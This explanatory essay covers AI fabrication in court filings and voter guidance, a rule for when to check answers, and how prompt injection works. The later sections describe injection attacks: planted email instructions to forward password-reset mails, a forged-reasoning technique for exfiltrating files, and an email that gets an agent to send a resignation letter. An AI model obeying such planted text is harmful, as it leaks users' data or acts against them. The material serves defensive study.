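Many entries in Charlotin's database record only a warning, though people often describe it as a list of sanctions. In a copy from January 2026, 21 of the 50 newest decisions ended in a warning and five in a fine or an order to pay costs. The court in *Gharavi v. Google* imposed no penalty because the lawyer had taken the non-existent citation from Bloomberg Law, a research service, and had not been reckless.

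Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list a monetary amount, with a median of $3,000, and 116 list a professional sanction. More than half list neither. The largest amount, about $110,000, was in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The amounts include both fines and the other side's legal fees, so they are a poor measure of how severely judges view the offence.

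Courts have been harsher with lawyers who concealed their errors. In February 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In June, another appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suggested that admitting the errors early might have helped them. Clients can suffer more than their lawyers. A New York federal court entered judgment against one company because its lawyer kept citing fake cases, including in the reply to an order to explain the earlier ones.

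In a Louisiana case from May 2026, errors reached the court even after a check had caught some. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft, which Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them. The lawyer had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course, but the judge still granted part of the motion. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers still win after such errors because they were right about the law.

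### An invented witness in a murder appeal

Most of these cases involve made-up precedents, but in New Mexico a lawyer, Stephen Aarons, submitted made-up testimony. He was handling the appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who was serving a life sentence for murdering his children's mother. The New Mexico Supreme Court (2025) lists the appeal's opening statement of issues under 3 April 2025.

Aarons used ChatGPT to summarise the trial. At a hearing, he said he had given it a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and expected "a bulletproof summary", according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*. He then filed a brief prepared with ChatGPT without verifying the facts or law in it.

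The brief included testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three other people, including statements about threats from the defendant and about the gunman's clothes. It misrepresented two of the court's earlier decisions as well. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) gives these details from the court's order.

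In August 2026 the court ordered Aarons to explain the material, and he appeared before the justices on 21 August. He admitted that he had not told his client about the false statements or about the proceedings against him. In a written order on 9 September, the court held Aarons in contempt and ordered him to pay $5,000 into a fund that protects clients. It referred him to the state's disciplinary board and barred him from appearing before the court until the board has dealt with the referral. The court also threw out all the written arguments in the appeal and gave Sandoval a public defender, so his case had to start again with new briefs seventeen months after the statement of issues.

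Aarons told Reuters that he had not understood how far AI could invent facts. The justices found this hard to believe after three years of news stories about lawyers and chatbots. But those stories were mostly about fake precedents, and a lawyer who had followed them might still have assumed that a model given a transcript would stick to it. The case shows that a model can fabricate even when it has the right document. The error would have been easy to catch, since a search of the transcript for the invented officers' names should have found nothing.

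### Chatbots on voting rules

Court records contain only errors that someone caught. In an audit, researchers ask a chatbot questions and grade every answer, so they can calculate an error rate. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on one audit before the American midterm elections. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran it for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, and tested seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features.

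In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. For example, Claude gave deadlines for online and postal registration in a Michigan election that were later than the real ones.

Error rates varied widely among the seven chatbots, so the 13.9% average is a poor guide to any one of them. Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the average for the other four was about 7%.

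Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its programming interface, where some of Claude's main safeguards may have been inactive. Voters use the app or website instead, which can behave differently. The nonprofit replied that its internal study had found similar results through both routes. That weakens the objection, though an outside comparison would be stronger evidence. In its statement, Microsoft did not dispute the findings and said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. If so, the October figure for Copilot may be out of date.

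An audit's error rate, like a benchmark's, applies only to the questions tested. The researchers used questions that voters really ask, but a model that relies on its training will do worse on voting rules than on most facts, because the rules differ between states and change between elections. The results are a good reason to confirm a registration deadline with an election office.

The audit also did not measure how many voters the errors misled. Some will have checked the date elsewhere, and others had already registered. Multiplying the 13.9% by the 66% from the workplace survey would not give the share of voters misled, because the 66% is the share of employees who have ever skipped a check. An estimate would require the share of answers that voters act on without checking, which neither the audit nor the survey recorded.

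## When to rely on an answer: stakes, checks and what each check catches

Checking a model's answer takes time, so it makes sense only when it is likely to prevent enough harm. A voter should confirm a registration deadline with the election office, but few people would bother to confirm an answer to an idle question about a film.

### A rule for when to check

Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss if someone acts on a wrong answer, d the chance that the check finds the error, and c the cost of checking. A check is worth doing when

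p × L × d > c

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of question, and a check costs $10 of the user's time and finds 90% of errors. If an error would cost $1,000, the check saves 0.05 × $1,000 × 0.9 = $45 on average, so it is worth doing. If an error would cost $100, the check saves an average of $4.50, which is less than it costs. The break-even point depends heavily on the model's reliability.

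| Share of answers that are right | Error cost above which a $10 check is worth doing |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | $11,111 |
| 99% | $1,111 |
| 95% | $222 |
| 75% | $44 |

Overestimating a model's reliability leads people to skip checks they should make. Suppose a user believes the model is right 95% of the time, but the true figure is 75%. If an error would cost $100, a $10 check would save $22.50 on average, so skipping it loses the user $12.50 per answer. The user would wrongly skip the check whenever an error would cost between $44 and $222.

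The rule assumes that a user who finds an error avoids the whole loss, that the check never rejects a right answer, and that the user will rely on any answer that passes. But in the example, about 0.5% of the answers that pass are still wrong. If an error would cost $1 million, relying on an answer that passes leads to an average loss of about $5,200, and the user may do better without the model's answer. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a related result for agents that act on stored information: a check has value only if its result could change the agent's decision.

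Many people already take the stakes into account. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% said that an important or high-stakes subject led them to double-check. Only 14 respondents said they always checked, and only 39 said they never did.

The numbers in the rule are usually guesses. Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how likely someone is to catch them.

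### Questions that tend to go wrong

A model's overall accuracy is a poor estimate of p for any one question. Facts that rarely appear in the training data are riskier than famous ones, as the theory of one-off facts predicts. Exact details such as names, dates, quotations and citations are also riskier, because a nearly right answer is still wrong.

Citations are the best-documented example. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The fabrication rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, so newer models are not always safer. These rates include only citations to cases that don't exist or whose name doesn't match the reference. In academic writing, *How LLMs Cite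 and Why It Matters* (2026) found fabrication rates from 11.4% to 56.8% across ten models.

Models are much better at recognising a right answer than at supplying exact details. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access. The best model chose the right option on 90.5% of multiple-choice questions. But when the models wrote their own answers, only about half of the laws and other legal sources they cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong source or did not exist.

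Answers about recent events are risky because a model without search has no information about what happened after its training data ends. Only one of 15 models tested correctly answered a question about a 2024 ruling of Colombia's Constitutional Court.

The evidence on false premises is mixed. A model may accept a mistaken assumption in the question and build on it, for example by explaining why a judge dissented from a ruling that the judge joined. Models also struggle when no answer is available. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which tested models on the contents of a computer terminal, even the best model gave a definite answer to about a quarter of the questions whose right answer was "cannot determine". But in a 2024 test of legal research tools, the tools were more accurate on false-premise questions than on any other type. The test included only 22 such questions, and they were the only ones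 for which graders also accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources.

Long conversations add to the risk. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found in *HalluHard* that models fabricated more in later turns, as they built on their earlier errors.

### What the checks can and can't find

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cited source | Invented sources, false quotations, unsupported claims | Mistakes in the source, important material the answer left out |
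| Give the model search tools | Outdated or half-remembered facts | Misread pages, pages that are wrong |
| Ask again in a fresh session | Guesses that vary between attempts | Errors the model repeats |
| Ask a second model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Errors both models share |
| Run code or redo a calculation | Invented functions, arithmetic slips | Wrong inputs, code that runs but does the wrong thing |

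### Opening the cited source

A working link is weak evidence for the claim beside it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from the web and checked their citations. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject has ruled out an invented source, but not the more common problem of a real source that doesn't support the claim.

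The true rate of support may be higher. The grader was a language model, and it marked a claim as unsupported if it was uncertain. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, including some that the source may not have been meant to support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on another benchmark ranged from 78% to 94%.

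Reading the cited source doesn't catch every error either. One legal tool answered a question about abortion law by citing a real case that was still valid, but it relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled. A reader could find that description in the cited case and still get the law wrong.

Omissions are even harder to catch. Williams notes that nothing in a legal brief points to a controlling case it omits, so the only way to find the omission is to repeat the research. Reading the cited sources cannot catch this kind of error however high the stakes, because d in the rule is zero.

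Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from court briefs and asked models with search tools to find them. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, including 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misrepresented rulings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was right about 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors.

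Some false alarms arose because the free database the models searched is incomplete. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of the genuine citations missing from the database, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds. Half of the excerpts from briefs contained planted errors. Errors are presumably rarer in ordinary filings, so an even larger share of the alarms there would be false. Such a checker can help a reader choose which citations to read first, but a citation it passes may still be wrong.

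### Giving the model search tools

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt, so the model can draw on them instead of its training. Companies that sell legal research tools promoted this as a way to eliminate fabrication. In 2024, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that kind of claim. They wrote or adapted just over 200 legal questions, registered them in advance and put them to three tools between March and May 2024. They graded the answers by hand.

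| Tool | Accurate and supported | Incomplete or refused | False or wrongly sourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools gave fewer false or wrongly sourced answers than GPT-4 without retrieval. But the two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI, answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy. The 17% to 33% range covers any answer that contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, though people often quote it as the rate at which these tools invent cases. In several errors, Westlaw's tool cited a real case but stated the opposite of what the court had decided. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more chances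 to contain an error.

These figures describe products from early 2024 and should not be used as current error rates. A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), put 200 American legal research questions to three specialist tools and ChatGPT in July 2025. When the products could respond, they were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist tools on average. On an overall measure that also rewarded good sources and clear writing, the products scored 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions involving more than one jurisdiction.

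The Vals results include neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw, so they do not show how much the tools in the 2024 study have improved. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published scores will overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

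Fan and colleagues measured the effect of search more directly by asking models difficult questions about law, research, medicine and programming, with follow-up questions. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of fabricated or unsupported claims from about 60% to 30%. Many of the remaining errors were false descriptions of real sources. For example, a model cited the right paper for the SimpleQA test but claimed that the test covers facts that change over time, although its designers required answers that don't change. The researchers chose obscure subjects, so ordinary questions should produce fewer errors, and newer models may do better.

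More searching can make a model's citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on two models' tool calls. With a limit of two, about 80% of each model's cited claims had support. With a limit of 150, the share fell to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine too many pages. If so, a search to check one claim is safer than a request for a long report.

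Recent court cases confirm that legal tools with retrieval still make errors, but they don't show how often. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without verifying them.

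### Asking again, or asking another model

Repeating a question can expose a guess, since guesses tend to vary between attempts. Another check is to ask the model to review its own work, but the conversation that produced the work can make the review less accurate. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Song scored each review from 0% to 100%, deducting for missed errors and false alarms. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, so most of the benefit came from not asking twice in the same conversation.

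A second model may notice different errors. Song's follow-up experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), used the same material, written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped simply because it is a good reviewer, rather than because it is a different model. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song worked alone and could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews, so the exact scores are less certain than the finding that even the best combination missed many errors.

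Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped.

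Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and a second model gives the same wrong answer to three of those ten. Comparing their answers exposes the other seven errors, so d, the share of errors the check catches, is 70%. Users still have to work out which model is right when the two disagree.

Asking many models does not solve this. In Manrique and colleagues' test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models did worse than the best model alone. The vote was right on only 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote included several weak models, so a vote among only the best might do better. Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate the overlap, because one plausible wrong option can mislead every model.

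Some pairs of models give the same wrong answers much less often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured this on difficult science questions, and its four example pairs ranged from 0.465 to 0.021, where zero means no shared wrong answers. Ordinary users can't easily tell how often their chatbots make the same mistakes, which may be why comparing chatbots was one of the least common checks in Warren and colleagues' survey, while looking for more information online was among the most common.

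### Running code or a calculation

Unlike most answers, code and arithmetic can be tested without trusting another text or another model's judgment. Fan and colleagues list typical fabrications in code, such as a command to install a package that doesn't exist or a call to a function that the library doesn't have. Running the affected line normally produces an error at once.

Running the code checks only the lines that execute, however, and code can run without errors while doing the wrong thing. A program meant to calculate an average after tax may calculate it before tax. The user needs a test case with a known answer to catch that mistake. Untested code can also do damage, so it is safest to run it in a sandbox.

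A calculation has a similar limit. The self-contradictory explanation in the experiment on sources put Brazil's share of South Americans at more than two thirds. Dividing the two populations it gave shows in seconds that the share is about half, but this would not reveal an error in either population figure.

### What practitioners advise

Lawyers have argued about checking more than most, because their errors become public and can lead to sanctions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recommends automated citation checkers and "actually locating and reading the case". It also repeats the 17% to 33% range as if it described today's tools.

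LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls people who still use the 2024 study against vendors "foolish and cringe", because the tools have improved so much. The article is equally dismissive of claims that models never fabricate, but it suggests that 99.9% accuracy might be enough for most uses. Checking every answer from a tool that accurate would mostly waste time. Magesh and colleagues cite a report on law firms' trials of AI products in which the need to verify output made any efficiency gains hard to measure.

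The American Bar Association takes a position between the two. As Williams explains, its 2024 ethics opinion lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, and allows less checking when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. New York's model court rule is stricter. Where a judge adopts it, anyone who files a document prepared with AI must independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material, whatever the expected savings.

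Much of this disagreement is about p, the chance of an error. If a tool's citations are right 99.9% of the time, a $10 check that catches 90% of errors is worth doing only when an error would cost more than about $11,100. At GPT-5.1's fabrication rate of 6.57%, that threshold drops to about $170, and almost any court filing has more than that at stake.

Few users have enough evidence to assume 99.9% accuracy. Someone who checks 100 answers of one kind and finds no errors can be reasonably sure only that the error rate is below about 3%, even if the checks are perfect. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

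## Why agents obey text they were only meant to read

Checking an agent's answer is too late if the agent has already followed instructions in a stranger's text. Prompt injection works because the model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to read in the same form.

### One sequence of tokens

An email assistant works from at least three kinds of text: the developer's instructions (the system message), the user's request, and the emails its tools fetch. Software joins them into one sequence of tokens before the model runs. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where the model F receives the prompt p and the data d joined end to end. If the data contains an instruction, nothing in this arrangement prevents the model from following it.

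The software labels each part of the input with special tokens that mark where a user's message or a tool's output begins and ends, and outsiders normally can't insert these tokens themselves. But the labels are also tokens in the sequence. As Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, the model converts a word into the same list of numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it, and all the numbers then go through the same calculation. The model learns during training how much weight to give the text after each label. No separate mechanism stops text with a low-ranking label from determining what the model does next.

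Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the style of a text had more influence than its label on the role a model assigned to it. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to estimate this role from the model's internal activity. The training data was identical web text wrapped in the labels for each of five roles, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. They then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. In four open models, the probes still rated the messages 76% to 88% likely to be user text and at most 20% likely to be tool output.

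This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a secret file. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it, and some versions stated that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe scored the command as least like user text, and 70% in the group where it scored the command as most like user text.

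Wording can affect compliance in other ways, so this result alone doesn't prove that confusion about roles is the cause. A second experiment strengthens the case. Ye and colleagues forged text in the style of a model's own private reasoning and added it to harmful requests, which succeeded 61% of the time. When another model rephrased the forgeries in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell to 10%. The probes have been tested only on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may separate roles better.

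### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into an SQL command such as "find the customer named ___". A visitor can type a name followed by a quotation mark and another command, and the database will run both. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries. They send the database the command with a blank in it, and the database interprets the command before filling in the blank. It then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a string to compare with other strings.

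A language model has no separate slot for data. To summarise an email, it has to run the email's tokens through the same calculation that produces its output. David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database treats instructions and data as different things, while a model only predicts the next token. Methods that train a model to favour instructions over data, or that highlight which text is data, add this distinction to a technology that lacks it.

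Developers also don't want a model to ignore everything in the data that reads like an instruction. A programming agent has to follow the installation steps in a README, and a user may tell an assistant to do whatever an email asks. Whether the agent should obey a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, so it can't be determined from syntax alone.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent can, and to limit the tools with ordinary software. An agent reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which researchers first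 described in the 1990s and which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can still make a model less likely to obey the wrong text. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed training models to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits with the higher ones and ignore it if it doesn't. For example, a car sales bot should agree when a customer asks it to speak Spanish, but not when the customer asks it to sell a car for $1.

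*The Instruction Hierarchy* trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, it split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed them at different levels of the hierarchy, such as the system and user messages, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For attacks, it trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the planted instruction. The training improved robustness by up to 63% on the paper's tests and helped against kinds of attack absent from the training data, but it also made the model refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks. For simplicity, the training examples treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as one to ignore, which would be too strict for an agent that needs to follow a README.

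OpenAI still uses this approach. Its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a ranking of system, developer, user and tool messages, and a set of training tasks that a short program can grade. In a typical task, a high-ranking message tells the model to answer only "yes" or "no", and a lower-ranking one is written to make it say something else. After training on these tasks, a version of GPT-5 Mini scored 91%, up from 76%, on one set of attacks in which users try to override developers' instructions. On conflicts between system and developer messages, its score stayed at 86%. Its win rate in ordinary chat against an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%. Researchers are still looking for better training examples, and *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) creates them from pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions.

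Training of this kind changes how likely a model is to obey planted text, but the text still reaches the model by the same route. If 9% of attacks get through and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give an attacker a 61% chance of at least one success. At 1%, 69 attempts give an even chance. This is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in security. An attacker can also search for the cases that fail and reuse them, whereas failures in ordinary use are spread over harmless and harmful cases alike.

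The model may also learn to recognise familiar attacks instead of learning who is speaking. Ye and colleagues tested this on six OpenAI models that score almost perfectly on standard safety tests. With a normal prompt injection, five of the six uploaded a secret file in at most 2% of attempts. When the researchers added forged reasoning to the same command, each of the six uploaded the file in 56% to 70% of attempts. OpenAI may since have trained its models against this forgery, but a defence that depends on recognising known attacks will be weak against new ones.

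Ranking also requires the software around the model to label text correctly every time. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that once a model has learned to defer to a high-ranking label, any software that puts a stranger's text under that label gives the stranger more influence.

### Whether better models are easier to fool

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the problem to the same ability that makes models useful. They follow instructions written in ordinary language, including instructions that don't come from their owner. Some practitioners conclude that better instruction-following makes injection easier, because a model that can handle unfamiliar formats will also accept a forged one. For example, a user playing a guessing game with a chatbot can paste in an invented transcript in which the chatbot concedes defeat. In November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude both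 still accepted such a transcript and agreed that the user had won.

However, evidence from attacks suggests that newer models are better at resisting simple attacks. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker could once steer an agent just by adding instructions to a Wikipedia article, but models have become less vulnerable to this as they have become smarter. In June 2026, Willison described a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. That August, Anthropic reported that all 720 attempts against its newer models in Claude Code, using 72 scenarios, had failed.

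Both results measure the model together with its safeguards. The emailed assistant had explicit rules against revealing credentials or running commands because of an email, and Claude Code had its automatic reviewer switched on. Anthropic commissioned its own test, although an outside company ran it. The number of scenarios matters more than the number of attempts, since repeated failures of one attack are little evidence about whether a new one would work. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the failure of all 72 would still be consistent with about 4% of other scenarios working.

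Models can get better at both following instructions and resisting injected ones, because developers train for each separately. They have become better at resisting crude commands, and attackers have responded by writing more plausible ones. OpenAI describes a 2025 email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, listed some routine tasks and mentioned that the reader's assistant had "full authorization" to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. Attackers can also falsify the data an agent relies on without including any instructions, and ranking instructions by priority doesn't prevent that.

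### The lethal trifecta in an email assistant

If some attacks will always get through, the damage depends on what the agent can do. An ordinary email assistant has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker could send a message asking the assistant to forward any password reset emails to a certain address and then delete them. When the user asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant reads the message, finds the reset emails and forwards them. Removing any one of the three capabilities would prevent this theft, but not other harms.

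| Capability removed | How the assistant would work | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Reads and answers messages at a separate public address, with no access to the user's inbox | Spam or fraud sent in the user's name |
| Untrusted content | Reads only messages from approved senders | Attacks from an approved sender's hijacked account, or in text that the sender forwards |
| External communication | Reads the whole inbox but can't send anything | False summaries, hidden warnings, and deleted mail if it has the power to delete |

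The first option removes most of the reason for having an email assistant. Private data and untrusted content are hard to separate in an inbox, because a new message can be both private and untrusted. The second option is more practical, but then the assistant can't help with mail from new senders.

Willison considers external communication the easiest of the three to restrict without making an agent much less useful, and vendors have begun to offer modes that do this. But some channels are easy to overlook. Loading an image from a web address sends a request to whoever owns the address, and that request can contain stolen text. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and when the user opened those messages, images in them could leak data.

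An attacker may also want the agent to take a harmful action rather than leak data. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated attacker discovered. An email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter.

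### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover harm of this kind. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

"Changing state" includes any lasting action, such as deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's example is a travel assistant that reads the web and has the user's personal details, so it must ask before booking anything. A research agent that can visit any site and fill in forms should run in a sandbox without the user's logins. A programming agent with access to production systems should read only material from trusted authors.

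Willison welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent with A and C can do harm without access to private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public wiki has no secrets to leak, but a comment could get it to vandalise the wiki.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. Without B, an agent can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the wiki agent has all three properties if the wiki matters to its owner. That answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because a developer has to consider everything the agent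 could alter, not just check for private data.

The exception for supervised agents is a bigger weakness. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. The rule also does not cover milder results of an attack, such as false information in the agent's answer.

### Whether the problem can be solved

The companies that build agents disagree about how fully prompt injection can be solved. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams, which people manage without eliminating. In March 2026 OpenAI added that it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist prompt injection better than a human would. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with scams, since companies can train people to spot scams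 but only OpenAI can fix its own technology. Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness", but says the Rule of Two is necessary only until models can reliably detect and refuse attacks.

Some people at Anthropic are more confident. After the 720 failed attempts, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blog post, had already complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said the flaw could be fixed.

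Pant and colleagues, who are independent researchers, offer a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models of the current design. They require that an agent's decisions about matters such as tool use never change when an attacker merely re-encodes the same content, for example by adding meaningless characters. Part of the proof concerns how well any method could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representation of it. If the two are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

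P = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With a TV of 0.98, even the best method would be wrong 1% of the time. The error is zero only if there is no overlap. The proof adds that an attacker has infinitely many ways to encode a message, and training can cover only a finite number of them.

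The theorem is narrower than a proof that prompt injection is unsolvable. Trusted and untrusted text use the same words, so they are certain to overlap when they first enter the model, but Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap persists in later stages, after the model has taken the labels into account. Their requirement also differs from resistance to injection, since a model that obeyed every malicious email, however it was encoded, would meet it. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a guarantee, but it doesn't predict how often attacks will work. It doesn't apply to systems in which separate software authorises tool calls, so an agent can have protections that its model can't provide.

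*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit for another kind of defence, a wrapper that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. If the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and always rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it can't make every output safe. A prompt on the border between safe and unsafe has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, so the wrapper has to leave it unchanged too. The wrapper can then make only slight changes to the unsafe prompts just beyond the border. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that blocks suspicious prompts outright, because such a filter treats two nearly identical prompts in completely different ways. It will still make mistakes, but this proof doesn't show that they are unavoidable.

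Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan say in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security) that general safeguards are impossible with today's models. At one point they call the problem unsolvable, but elsewhere they say more carefully that nobody knows whether a model that takes commands and untrusted input through the same channel could ever be immune. The more careful claim fits the evidence better, because both proofs depend on assumptions that a new design might avoid. Ye and colleagues also say the problem could be solved if researchers can get models to keep roles separate internally instead of judging them by style.

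Even if a model always knew who wrote a piece of text, deciding whether to follow it would be difficult. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions say to run a command before testing it. The command downloads a program that steals data. A programming agent often has to follow instructions like these to do its job, and malicious instructions can look exactly like legitimate ones.

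## Attack experiments: what success rates show and what they leave out

Researchers measure how often agents follow planted instructions by attacking them in simulated workplaces. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Like a chatbot's error rate, it applies only to the cases tested, and a real attacker will look for others.

### How an injection test works

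*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced four simulated settings that many later studies have reused. They are an office with email, a calendar and cloud files; a team on the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains invented data and tools that can read and change the data.

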